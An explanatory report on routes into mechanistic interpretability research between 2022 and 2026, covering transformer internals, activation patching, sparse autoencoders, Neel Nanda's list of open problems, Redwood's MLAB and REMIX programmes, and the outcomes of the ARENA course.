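# Training programs and open-problem lists as routes into mechanistic interpretability

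## What the field was in 2022 and why it was hard to enter

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal computations that produce it. An automatic training process, rather than an engineer, creates those computations by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good. Even the people who ran the training do not know what method the finished network uses. Between 2022 and 2025, many newcomers entered the field by four routes: published lists of open problems, the ARENA coding course, the REMIX research programme at the non-profit Redwood Research, and the mentored interpretability groups of the MATS fellowship. The field they entered had few experienced people and little teaching material, but its experiments were unusually cheap to run.

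### What an explanation has to explain

The documentation of TransformerLens, a public software library for looking inside language models, includes a prompt that describes John and Mary going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to". A GPT-2 model, one of a family of small language models that OpenAI published in 2019, gives "Mary" a probability of 70 per cent as the next word. Ordinary testing would record only that the model got it right. To explain the answer mechanistically, a researcher has to identify which parts of the network detected that John appears twice, and how that led to the other name.

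Researchers at Redwood Research had studied this behaviour, which they named indirect object identification, in the smallest GPT-2 model. When Redwood announced REMIX in October 2022, it reported that they had located the components involved and described the role of each. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides such work into three steps: breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. Beginners found the third step hardest.

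### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), processes all positions in parallel, and at each position scores every possible next token. Neel Nanda, who had worked on interpretability at the AI company Anthropic and was about to join DeepMind, explained the main parts of a transformer on the podcast AXRP (2023).

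The network keeps a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. In GPT-2 small the list has 768 entries. Each layer reads the list and adds its output to it, so later layers can use information from earlier ones. The final list determines the prediction.

An attention head moves information between positions. It assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the current one. Layers of neurons between the attention layers then process the information at each position separately.

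A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that is claimed to carry out one behaviour. The standard example is induction, the completion of a repeated phrase. Suppose a text mentions "Neel Nanda" and later reaches "Neel" again. A head in an early layer has already recorded at the position of "Nanda" that the preceding token was "Neel". At the second "Neel", a head in a later layer uses this record to give that position a high weight and copies "Nanda" forward as the prediction. The circuit needs two heads in succession because, as Nanda explained in The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* (2023), a single head compares positions one by one and cannot directly detect which ones are adjacent.

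### Activation patching with one changed surname

Activation patching, the field's basic experiment, replaces an internal value of a model with its value from another input to see whether the output depends on it. The tutorial *How to Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability in 50 Lines* uses two prompts that differ in one surname. One reads "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex" and the other has "Carroll" in place of "Hart". A model that keeps track of the name should favor "Hart" as the next word in the first case and "Carroll" in the second. Somewhere in the network, information about the surname must move from the middle of the text to the end.

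To find out where, the experimenter runs the model on both prompts and saves the residual stream at every layer and position. She then runs the Hart prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position she overwrites the residual stream with the saved value from the Carroll run. The rest of the computation proceeds as usual. Let *d* be the score of "Hart" minus the score of "Carroll". A common way to express the effect of the patch is

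effect = (*d* in the Hart run − *d* in the patched run) / (*d* in the Hart run − *d* in the Carroll run).

If *d* were 3 in the Hart run and −3 in the Carroll run, and the patch moved it from 3 to −2.4, the effect would be 5.4/6, or 0.9. That one replaced value would account for nine tenths of the difference in *d* between the two sentences. An effect of zero means the replacement did not change *d*.

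Repeating this patch at every layer and position gives a map of its effects. The results at the input and after the last layer are predictable. At the input, the two prompts differ only at the surname, so a patch there has an effect of 1 and a patch anywhere else has none. After the last layer, only the final position matters. The most informative layers are those in between, where the effect fades at the surname and appears at the last word. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the experimenter can then patch the heads in those layers one at a time. GPT-2 small has twelve layers and the prompt has about eight tokens, so the whole map takes roughly a hundred runs of a small model.

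The choice of the second prompt limits what the experiment can detect. Both sentences have a surname in the same place, so patching between them can't show how the network represents that a surname belongs there. The tutorial also lists a prompt that ends in "Sarah" instead of "Alex", and a comparison with that one would isolate the repeated first name. A beginner can copy the code for such an experiment in an afternoon, but learning which pair of sentences to compare takes longer.

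### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Patching shows where a network holds information, but not how to read it. Reading it would be simplest if each neuron represented one feature, meaning a property of the input such as "this token is a verb". Researchers had often found roughly this in image models, but in language models they ran into superposition. The network represents features as directions in the space of neuron values and packs in many more features than it has neurons, which causes some interference between them. A single neuron may then respond to several unrelated things. Nanda told AXRP that researchers understood attention heads much better than neurons, partly for this reason.

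A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing superposition. It is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal values as a sum of a few, hopefully interpretable, features:

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x* is the list of internal values, *b* is a constant, each *d* is a learned direction, and each *f* is the strength of one feature on the current input. The number of features *m* is usually much larger than the length of *x*, but training penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once, so almost all the *f* values are zero on any given input. This procedure does not guarantee that a person can tell what a feature means.

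Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) came into wide use only after 2022, so the first newcomers mostly studied attention heads and circuits. Later newcomers joined a field that shared a strong interest in SAEs. Robert Wiblin, summarising a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, called SAEs the field's biggest bet and said they had fallen short of early hopes.

### Few supervisors and an unwritten craft

The work of 2022 came from a few places. Chris Olah, who had led the early research on circuits in image models at OpenAI, now led a group at Anthropic. Redwood had its own interpretability researchers in Berkeley. David Bau and Kevin Meng had studied how language models recall facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, and Nanda worked independently for a time after he left Anthropic. On The Inside View, Nanda agreed with his interviewer that the field had about five people when he started, and he put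 the number in 2023 at 30 to 50. Both figures were rough estimates made in conversation, and nobody had made a count.

Nanda's path shows how people entered the field before there were training programmes. After a mathematics degree, he spent a year on internships at three organisations that worked on AI safety, but by his account none of the projects really suited him. Anthropic then offered him a job under Olah, who would train him personally. Such an apprenticeship is hard to improve on, but it requires a senior researcher with room to take someone on. Nanda also recalled thinking that a newcomer could become one of the world's top researchers in the subject within a year. That attracted ambitious people, but it also meant that the next group's supervisors had often only just learned the work themselves. Nanda was soon mentoring nine people at once through MATS.

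They were largely teaching judgement. Redwood Research said the lack of a clear standard of evidence was a big bottleneck to spreading interpretability work across many people, and hoped that causal scrubbing, its new test for explanations, would help. In one of Redwood's own experiments, researchers removed the influence of the circuit they thought was mainly responsible for indirect object identification. The model still performed the task almost as well, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. Without guidance, someone seeing this result could easily have concluded that the circuit was wrong.

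Attention weights can also mislead beginners. A head's weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute often puts its weight on the first token, and a beginner who plots the weights may conclude that this token matters greatly to the model. The position that a head copies from may also hold information that earlier heads moved there, so the word at that position may not show what the head is copying. Nanda's *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, a guide for beginners, says that junior researchers' most common mistake is to build an elaborate explanation of a behaviour and miss a simple one.

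Published papers taught little of this, and there were few worked examples to imitate. At the time of the AXRP interview, Nanda counted three well-understood circuits in real language models and wanted at least twenty. Some of the teaching was improvised. He once recorded himself talking through an Anthropic paper for three hours, using a laptop microphone and drawing diagrams on the trackpad. Several people told him they understood the paper only after watching. He later recorded seven hours of his own research to show how he chose his next experiment.

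### Why beginners could start anyway

Despite these obstacles, beginners could try the work with little time or equipment. Nanda's *Concrete Steps* said that someone who had learned the basics could run simple experiments on small models "within minutes, not hours or days". GPT-2 Medium, a model with roughly 300 million parameters, ran in a free Google Colab notebook, a web page for writing code and running it on Google's hardware. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for hackathon participants, told them they needed only a smallish model that someone else had trained and code from an existing demonstration. It described the field as easier to enter than other areas of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

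The experiments were also easier to control than those in most sciences. A researcher can rerun a network on the same input, or change one word and nothing else, and record any internal value. Redwood therefore welcomed applicants with a background in economics, biology or physics, and did not require experience in interpretability.

There was also some reason to think that work on small models would matter. Anthropic's researchers first found induction heads in a two-layer model without neuron layers, then found them in models of up to 13 billion parameters. This is the best case for studying small systems, but Nanda conceded on the AXRP podcast that critics could fairly call the field's examples cherry-picked. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood similarly admitted in the REMIX announcement that his colleagues had chosen behaviours they expected to be easy to interpret. He suspected that most of what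 language models do consists of many small correlations with no neat algorithm behind them.

So a newcomer in 2022 could produce a result in a day and might have nobody to say whether it was true.

### From MLAB to the four routes

The forerunner of the training programmes taught general machine learning. Redwood Research's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* advertised three weeks of instruction for about twenty people, starting on 3 January 2022, with all expenses paid, and 28 eventually took part. They worked in pairs for about eight hours a day. They wrote the image classifier ResNet and the language models BERT and GPT-2 from scratch, loaded the weights of the real models into their own code, and tried interpretability techniques on the results. Redwood Research planned a second round in August, with about 40 places and more systematic teaching on how transformers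 work internally.

Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first round, although about two thirds of the participants were students who could not yet take a job. Because Redwood had also turned away many applicants, the hires show that MLAB was a good place to find staff, but not how much its three weeks taught people who were already strong programmers. Redwood later modelled the opening week of REMIX on MLAB, and a bootcamp in England in spring 2023 used a curriculum based on MLAB's. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised that bootcamp to people with no machine-learning experience.

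Most of the routes into interpretability itself opened within a few months of one another.

| When | Route | What it mainly supplied |
|---|---|---|
| January and August 2022 | MLAB, the forerunner | General machine-learning skill |
| Winter 2022–23 | MATS interpretability streams | A supervisor |
| Winter 2022–23 | REMIX | A cohort, with a shared method |
| Around the end of 2022 | Nanda's list of 200 open problems | A question |
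| From 2023 | ARENA | Skill in the field's own techniques |

Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* was free online, while the training programmes had to select participants. The winter 2022 round of SERI MATS (later MATS) began with remote training and a research sprint, then continued in person in Berkeley. It paid stipends of $6,000 for completing the training and $16,000 for completing the scholars programme. A person could also combine the routes by learning the techniques on a course, working on a problem from the list and then applying to a mentor with the result.

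To judge these routes, we need to know how much of the field's growth they caused and how they affected the quality of its research. Counting the graduates who now work in interpretability cannot settle the first question, because the programs chose people who were already able and interested, and some of them would have found a way in as Nanda did. We need to estimate the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programs. As for quality, new researchers could supply the worked examples and independent checks that the field lacked in 2022, or they could produce attractive explanations faster than its few experienced researchers could test them.

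## Lists of open problems and how they made research small enough to start

A newcomer with a free notebook and a copy of GPT-2 still had to decide what to investigate. Supervisors usually choose for their students, because it takes experience to tell a question that a beginner can answer in two weeks from one too hard for a research team. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which he began publishing in December 2022, offered anyone problems to choose from. He wrote it mainly for people new to the field and gave little space to important problems that were hard to state concretely.

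### Nine categories and four grades

Nanda's series starts with his guide for beginners, followed by an introduction and nine posts, one for each category of problem. It contains more problems than its title suggests. A volunteer listed them in a Coda document, an online table, so that readers could filter them. The table has 339 rows, though some are parts of a single project.

| Category | Problems | With grade A | Example |
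|---|---|---|---|
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | Work out what one neuron in a one-layer model does |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | Explain how a model continues "Monday, Tuesday" |
| Algorithmic tasks | 33 | 9 | Explain a small network that sorts lists |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 | Vary the features in a toy model and see what changes |
| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Look for a sudden change as a model learns indirect object identification |
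| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | Find a case in which activation patching misleads |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Write a curve detector by hand |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | Explain why an agent pursues the wrong goal |
| Learned features | 63 | 25 | Look for neurons that react to Python code |

Nanda graded each problem's difficulty from A to D. An A meant a few days to two weeks of work for someone who had learned the basics. A beginner could also attempt a B, but should expect it to take at least several weeks. A C could take an intern two or three months, and a D was an ambitious idea that still needed a plan. He called these grades very rough guesses and often gave a range.

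The Coda document gives each problem a single difficulty rating, with 64 As, 169 Bs, 91 Cs and 15 Ds. By Nanda's guess, more than two thirds of the problems were within a beginner's reach. The true share is probably a little lower, because when a problem had a range of ratings, the volunteer sometimes kept only the easier end.

Many of the A problems needed almost no programming. Nanda had built a website called Neuroscope, which displays the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in several language models. A reader could browse it until they found a neuron that seemed to respond to something specific, such as Python code, then write new texts that should and should not activate it. For other problems, most of the code already existed. One A problem was to check whether a different family of models uses the same circuit for indirect object identification, and Nanda expected that people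 could copy Redwood's code almost exactly.

Nine problems involved finding cases where an existing technique fails. Nanda's hint for activation patching was to look for outputs that depend on more than one internal value. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the name "Mary" on its own. Patching one head changes nothing because the other still supplies the name, so a researcher who tests heads one at a time would wrongly dismiss both. Problems like this let newcomers check the field's methods as well as apply them.

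### How to prepare and how to choose

The beginner's guide gave readers a test for each stage, so that those without a teacher could tell when to move on. They were to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then write GPT-2 themselves in a notebook that checked their code, then work through a tutorial until they understood 80 per cent of the solutions. When a reader asked how long this would take, Nanda guessed 10 to 40 hours for general machine learning, 10 to 20 for the transformer, 10 to 20 for the tools and 5 to 20 for the field's ideas, a total of 35 to 100 hours. He stressed how uncertain he was, and left the figures out of the guide so that slower readers would not feel they had failed.

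For people with less time, the *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide* reduced the preparation to watching a video about transformers and skimming a demonstration notebook, after which readers picked a problem and started working on it.

Nanda advised beginners to choose a problem rated A or B that looked far too easy, because newcomers badly misjudge difficulty. Anyone overwhelmed by the choice could pick five problems, spend a day or two on each and keep the best one. He warned against spending weeks on software or a polished proposal before running a first experiment. Once beginners had an explanation, he advised them to make many small changes to the prompt and see which ones broke the behaviour, looking for evidence against the explanation as well as for it.

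He wrote that important original research is hard, especially as a first project without a mentor, and that a failed project was still a win if it taught someone the skills. He had limited time to mentor, so he suggested writing to junior researchers such as PhD students. By his standard, someone who spent three weeks on a problem, published nothing and then did well on a MATS application would count as a success, so counting finished papers misses much of the list's purpose.

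### Five seconds of computing

The projects were cheap because the models were small and already trained. A typical first experiment is to patch every attention head in GPT-2 small, one at a time, and see which ones matter. The model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so there are 144 heads to patch. Take 100 prompts of 15 tokens, or 1,500 tokens in all. To process one token, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. With 124 million parameters, the whole experiment needs about

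2 × 124 million × 1,500 × 144 ≈ 5 × 10¹³ operations.

A graphics card that sustains ten trillion operations a second finishes the computation in about five seconds. Loading the data and starting each run add to this, but the researcher still gets the result quickly. If the prompts turn out to be badly chosen, she can write new ones and repeat everything within minutes.

A finer search or a larger model quickly increases the running time. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, 256 times its number of heads, so patching them individually would take the same card about 23 minutes. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, has 448 heads. Patching those on the same prompts takes about 150 times as many operations as the original experiment, or 13 minutes. That is still practical, but GPT-J needs far more memory, and Nanda described models of this size as a pain to use and anything larger as not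 worth a beginner's effort.

Problems on algorithmic tasks required training a network, but it usually had only one layer. Most beginners could not train an ordinary language model from scratch, and the list seldom required them to.

### What TransformerLens took off the researcher's hands

Besides computing power, researchers needed a way to read a model's internal values. Ordinary machine-learning software returns the model's output and discards most of these values. To recover one, a researcher has to find the right place in code that somebody else wrote for another purpose and attach a function there. The code for a different model may use other names and arrange the same calculation differently, so the researcher has to redo much of the work.

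TransformerLens loads the published weights of many models into one common design, so the output of the third head in layer seven, for example, has the same name in every model. One command runs a model and saves all its internal values, and another runs it while a short function written by the user overwrites a chosen value. Together they reduce activation patching to a loop of a few lines. The library also offers very small language models that Nanda had trained himself, including copies saved at successive points during training, so a beginner could study when a circuit appears without having to train a model.

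One of the problems Nanda suggested was studying T5 XXL, a language model with 11 billion parameters that TransformerLens did not support. He rated its difficulty C and warned readers to "expect major infrastructure pain".

Four of the A problems on the list were to write code that automatically finds a known type of attention head, such as an induction head, with a suggestion to add the code to TransformerLens. A beginner could make a useful contribution this way without discovering anything new about a model, and later beginners could use the code.

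### An A problem about dropout

One of the shortest problems on the list is "Does dropout create a privileged basis?" Dropout sets a random selection of a layer's values to zero at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. A layer has a privileged basis if its individual values are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of them. This matters to interpretability because researchers who inspect values one by one assume that each value means something on its own.

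Nanda proposed testing this in a toy model that Anthropic's researchers had used to study superposition. The model takes a list of features *x*, squeezes it into a shorter hidden list *Wx*, and tries to rebuild the original:

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Here *W* is a table of learned numbers, *W*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and a hidden list of two numbers, *W* contains only ten numbers.

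Without dropout, the individual hidden values have no special role. Suppose we rotate the hidden list, replacing *W* with *RW*, where *R* is a rotation. Then

(*RW*)ᵀ(*RW*) = *W*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*RW* = *W*ᵀ*W*,

because *R*ᵀ*R* cancels out for any rotation. The hidden values have all changed, but the output is exactly the same. The quality of the output therefore gives the training process no reason to prefer a solution in which each feature lines up with one hidden value.

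Dropout inserts a table *D* between the two steps, with zeros for the hidden values it removes, so the middle of the formula becomes *W*ᵀ*DW*. After a rotation it is *W*ᵀ*R*ᵀ*DRW*, where *R*ᵀ and *R* generally don't cancel because *D* is between them. Losing a hidden value does less damage under some rotations than others, so training can favour those rotations.

The algebra shows only that dropout could create a privileged basis. Testing whether it does means training the model with and without dropout and looking at *W*. Lewis Smith concluded that it does and posted the results. A project like this requires some linear algebra, a model that trains on a laptop and a few careful plots, which fits the description of an A problem.

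The *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, which Jay Bailey made from Nanda's list, links to Smith's post. The link shows that the post answers the question, but not that Smith took it from the list. Another person had signed up for the same problem on 14 April 2023.

The list's influence is even less clear for the problem on continuing sequences such as "1 2 3 4". A hackathon participant found that several such tasks share components in GPT-2, including a head that outputs the next member of the sequence, and described their own work as rushed and crude. The spreadsheet links to two pieces of related work, a later post on how GPT-2 small handles time and a December 2023 paper that continued it. The researchers may have started from the list or noticed the same obvious question as Nanda on their own.

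### Who took the problems up

Bailey wanted people to find problems quickly, avoid duplicating work and meet collaborators. His spreadsheet has one column for finished work and another for people who have started or want to start. The volunteer's Coda document has similar columns, plus one for requests for help.

The earliest count comes from a small play-money prediction market, *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023). Its creator counted 12 problems with existing work on 20 July 2023, about seven months after the list appeared. That is 6 per cent of 200, or under 4 per cent of the 339 rows. At one point the market price implied a share of 23 per cent by the start of 2025.

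By September 2025, Bailey's spreadsheet listed finished or partial work on at least 17 of its first 98 problems, and three more entries were ambiguous. Those 98 problems cover only the first three categories and the start of the fourth, so the count can't be reliably extrapolated to the whole list. The count is still higher than the market's figure for all nine categories two years earlier.

The spreadsheet lists finished work for none of the 23 problems on toy language models, six of the 38 on circuits in real language models, and between nine and twelve of the 33 on algorithmic tasks. Algorithmic tasks such as sorting a list have a correct answer for every input, and the networks are tiny, so a beginner can tell whether an explanation works. Nanda had recommended them as practice for this reason, but warned that they were less useful than studying language models. If the spreadsheet is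 a fair guide, people mostly finished the problems he thought were easiest to check rather than the ones he expected the field to learn most from.

Self-reporting misses much of the work on these problems. To enter a result, someone has to know that the trackers exist, leave a comment and wait for a maintainer to approve it. A researcher who answered a question without having seen the list would have no reason to report it. People who gave up after a month also had little reason to say so, although that could have helped the next person to choose the problem.

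People signed up for Nanda's problems on two trackers, a spreadsheet and a Coda document, so they could miss each other's entries. In November 2023 someone signed up on the spreadsheet to train one network on several arithmetic tasks and see whether it reuses the same circuits. In January 2024 someone else signed up for the same problem on the Coda document, quite possibly without knowing about the first person. The trackers probably undercount research on Nanda's questions, but they may still overstate how much research his list caused, since contributors added any work that seemed relevant.

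The sign-ups are better evidence that the list led people to a problem, since these people had read it and picked something from it. One person planned a bachelor's thesis on a network trained to play Othello. Another chose the problem of how models close brackets as a project for an introductory AI safety course. The volunteer who built the Coda document signed up for five problems on superposition within three weeks in spring 2023. The sign-ups don't show whether any of this work produced results.

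### Ageing and replacement

In July 2024 Nanda added a note saying he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems worth working on. The list did not mention sparse autoencoders, which he now considered one of the more interesting areas. At least five people still signed up for problems on the spreadsheet between August 2024 and May 2025. One chose five-digit addition, for which another researcher had already published an explanation in October 2023.

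Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published several dozen project ideas in 2024 because Nanda's list had aged. Its interpretability team had finished some projects and come up with more ideas for new ones than it could pursue. The team said earlier lists had been very useful to people entering the field, but that many of Nanda's problems no longer reflected what some researchers saw as the frontier.

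Many of the new ideas concerned sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder is a small network like a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what a layer of neurons does to its input instead of rewriting the values at a single point. Some proposals were modest, such as testing whether a different starting point improves training. One of the more ambitious was to write Python code for everything researchers understood about a tiny language model trained on children's stories, then compare the code's predictions with the model's. This would measure how much they could explain, which a collection of appealing examples cannot do.

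These projects could take more computation than the patching experiments of 2022. Training a sparse autoencoder on the internal values of GPT-2 small for 100 million tokens of text requires running the model on that text. That step alone takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, more than 400 times as many as patching all the model's heads on 100 short prompts. Beginners could avoid much of this computation by downloading autoencoders that others had trained, much as they had earlier relied on TransformerLens. But those autoencoders varied in quality, and Apollo's team noted that their quality was hard to judge. The team proposed, among other projects, building public benchmarks to measure it.

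Nanda graded his problems by difficulty. Apollo's list instead gave the name of the person who proposed each idea, and the team invited interested readers to get in touch. Newcomers therefore had someone to ask, but less help judging whether they could manage a project. The team also warned that some ideas were vague and that not every member thought every project was a high priority.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* has a title very close to Nanda's, but it addresses the field as a whole. Sharkey and 28 co-authors from companies, universities and non-profit organisations contributed to it, and Apollo Research combined their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. The final version was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, eight months after the preprint. The paper groups problems under methods, applications and social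 questions, and starts from goals such as detecting dangerous reasoning in an AI system or predicting how it will behave in new situations. One of the problems is that current ways of breaking a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations. A funder can plan a programme around that problem, but it is too large for a student's weekend project.

Several of these lists had contributors in common. Sharkey and Arthur Conmy both commented on Nanda's draft in 2022. Sharkey later contributed ideas to Apollo's list, and all three co-wrote the 2025 paper. This overlap helped beginners, who could trust that experienced researchers found the questions interesting. It also meant that a small group decided what many newcomers would work on first.

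Researchers were also starting to study how to automate some of the work beginners did. Sharkey and colleagues devoted a section to automating steps of interpretability. Nanda had already asked in 2022 whether GPT-3 could spot the pattern in texts that activate a neuron, or write the pairs of prompts that activation patching needs. Newcomers did both by hand at the time, and learned from it how easily they could draw the wrong conclusion from a neuron or a prompt.

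Nanda's suggestions also changed. In 2025 he encouraged applicants to his MATS stream to compare a model before and after further training, such as a basic language model and its chat version, and to start with one specific ability, such as refusing a request. His 2022 list already included ten problems about comparing two models. Two were to build tools, and the other eight were to compare the models' outputs, weights or internal values.

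## The ARENA course, from exercises to a first project

Nanda wrote his list for readers who could already write a transformer and use the field's tools, and he guessed that a beginner would need 35 to 100 hours to learn both. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches those skills in a full-time course in London and publishes its exercises online for free. Almost all the evidence about its results comes from the London course, although the online material has had many more users.

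O'Rourke and McDougall, who ran the second round in 2023, built the curriculum from MLAB and Jacob Hilton's deep learning course, using feedback from the first round. Much of the interpretability chapter drew on material Nanda had published.

### Who gets a place

Applicants fill in a form, take a coding test and then have an interview. ARENA looks for people who can program well, especially in Python, and who are likely to work on AI safety rather than on AI in general. For round 8.0, in May and June 2026, ARENA received 571 applications. Twenty-seven people started and 26 finished.

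Many of them were not beginners. Twelve of the 26 held or were working towards a doctorate, and eight came from AI safety jobs or fellowships. ARENA describes the course as not truly entry-level. One participant in round 5.0, Liza Tennant, already specialised in reinforcement learning and gave a guest talk on it. The London course therefore serves both programmers moving into the field and researchers who already work in or near it and want to fill a gap in their knowledge.

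### Five weeks in pairs

The course opens with an optional week on neural networks and PyTorch, the standard software for building them. The second week covers transformers and interpretability. The third covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and the fourth covers evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Participants spend the last week on a capstone, a short project of their own.

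The 2023 round lasted six weeks and gave interpretability eight of its 24 taught days. O'Rourke and McDougall thought this was too much and wanted a more balanced course. ARENA added the week on evaluations in 2024, and interpretability now gets five days.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, an essay by a former participant who later taught on the course, includes a typical timetable. A lecture starts at ten, and participants then do exercises until six, with lunch and afternoon breaks, which leaves about six hours of work a day. The weeks on neural networks and interpretability together take roughly 60 hours, within the range Nanda guessed for a beginner working alone.

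Participants do the exercises in pairs at one computer. At the end of each day they fill in a two-minute form, and a program uses their answers to match them with people they work well with. Anyone who gets stuck can message a teaching assistant for help. The exercises come with written solutions and unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a participant's code gives the right result.

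ARENA usually provides more material than a pair can finish in a day, and it advises people to skip exercises or look at the solutions when time is short. The essay's author got to only two of the five large exercise sets offered in the last three days of interpretability week. The author later returned as a teaching assistant and could help people with the other three after skimming just the start of each.

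### Finding an induction head with random tokens

One topic of the interpretability week is induction heads, which complete repeated phrases. In a typical exercise, students write code that finds these heads automatically, much like four of the easiest problems on Nanda's list.

The student draws 50 tokens at random and feeds the model that sequence twice in a row. She uses random tokens because the model can predict ordinary text without copying. After "New", for example, it might predict "York" simply because the phrase is common. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the model's predictions will almost always be wrong during the first copy of the random sequence, but during the second it can get nearly every token right by using the first. A sharp improvement when the second copy begins therefore shows that the model is copying.

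Random tokens also make it clear where the head should attend. Fifty tokens drawn at random from 50,000 include a repeat only about one time in 40, so each token in the second copy usually has exactly one earlier match.

In a 50-token sequence repeated once, with positions numbered from 0 to 99, the token at position *i* in the second half first appeared at position *i* − 50. An induction head attends to the token that came next, at position *i* − 49. At position 60, for example, the current token first appeared at position 10, so the head should attend to position 11 and copy the token there.

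Let *A*(*i*, *j*) be the attention weight that a head at position *i* gives to position *j*. The head's induction score is its average weight on the expected position:

score = [*A*(50, 1) + *A*(51, 2) + … + *A*(99, 50)] / 50

A perfect induction head scores 1. A head that always attends to the preceding token scores 0, and one that spreads its attention evenly over every position available to it scores about 0.014, so a head that scores 0.6 is easy to spot. One run of the model gives every head's attention weights, so the student can score all 144 heads in GPT-2 small at once.

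The student can easily get the offset wrong by one position. If she types 50 instead of 49, the code still runs, but it finds heads that attend to the earlier copy of the current token. Such heads do exist, so the result can look convincing. A unit test with a known answer catches the mistake immediately, but in her own research she would have to think of such a check herself.

### What the exercise leaves out

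By this point the student can load a model, record what its heads do and turn a description of a head into a score. She has not yet shown that the head causes the copying, because the score only measures where the head attends. To test this, she could replace the head's output with its output on an unrelated random sequence and see whether the model's predictions in the second half get worse. She could also check whether the head does something else on ordinary text.

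Someone else had also made most of the scientific decisions in the exercise. They had chosen the behaviour, thought of repeating random tokens and worked out which position mattered, and she knew from the start that there was something to find.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, whose author was by then a research manager at MATS, argued that new researchers most need practice in making these decisions. It proposed replacing the taught weeks with four one-week research sprints and requiring applicants to know the existing exercises. Participants would set up their own experiments, with fellows from programmes such as MATS as mentors.

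James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, replied that he would expect such sprints to teach more if everyone had already done the exercises. He doubted whether enough people would, since they generally struggle to get through the material alone. Another commenter calculated that someone who set aside one day every two weeks would need most of a year to qualify. The essay's author answered that a few of the exercise sets contain most of the value.

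The two sides mostly agree about what the exercises teach but disagree about how many capable people would learn it without the course. Neither side has good data on that number.

### The capstone

Participants currently practise choosing a question mainly in the capstone. In 2023, one project followed how information moves through a language model during a long prompt. Another looked for a direction in a GPT-2 model's internal values that separates true statements from false ones. A third studied a maze-solving network that had learned the wrong goal. O'Rourke and McDougall found the projects much better than they had expected, and several participants continued theirs long after the course. Of the 15 people who answered a question about the capstone, 12 agreed that it had given them a clearer idea of independent research and prepared them better for it.

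The capstone lasts five days, and since 2025 ARENA has used the same week for career talks and meetings with former participants. Five days are enough for a first experiment but leave little time to discover that the question was badly chosen and start again. After round 4.0, ARENA thought many capstones could become publications if their creators had feedback and collaborators, and it planned to offer more help. Participants in later rounds still asked for a longer project. Round 8.0 also included a hackathon, which gave participants a second short project.

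Across rounds 5.0, 6.0 and 7.0, only six of 78 respondents mentioned the capstone when ARENA asked what they had gained most from the course. Respondents more often named technical skills, confidence or the people they had met.

### Seven rounds in numbers

ARENA has published an impact report on every round since 4.0. In the table below, participants rated their own enjoyment and skills out of 10, except where another scale appears. "Circuit finding" is their confidence that they could do tasks such as identifying a circuit.

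| Round | Participants | Enjoyment | Interpretability, before → after | Circuit finding, before → after | Safety job at the end | Applying or planning to apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, May–June 2023 | 16 survey replies | No average given | Not measured | Not measured | 1 | Not counted |
| 3.0, early 2024 | 11 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | 33 | 9.1 | End only: 5.6 out of 7 on three tasks | – | 4 | 24 |
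| 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 9.3 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 4.0 → 8.0 | 8 | 19 |
| 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | 27 | 8.9 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4 | 23 |
| 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | 29 | 9.7 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 4.2 → 8.7 | None reported | 24 or 25 |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 8.8 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 4.3 → 7.9 | 6 | 13 |

In round 6.0, one person with a job offer was also still applying or planning to apply. Four more people in round 7.0 and six more in round 8.0 were already in a hiring process. The entry for 7.0 is "24 or 25" because the figures in the summary of ARENA's report differ slightly from those in the body.

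From round 4.0 to round 8.0, 22 of 143 participants (about 15 per cent) had a full-time safety job or a confirmed offer on the last day of the course. At least half of these 22 did not get the job or offer through the course. All six of those in round 8.0 had their offers before it began, and ARENA noted that most of the eight in round 5.0 did as well. Some had come because the course would help them in a job they had already accepted.

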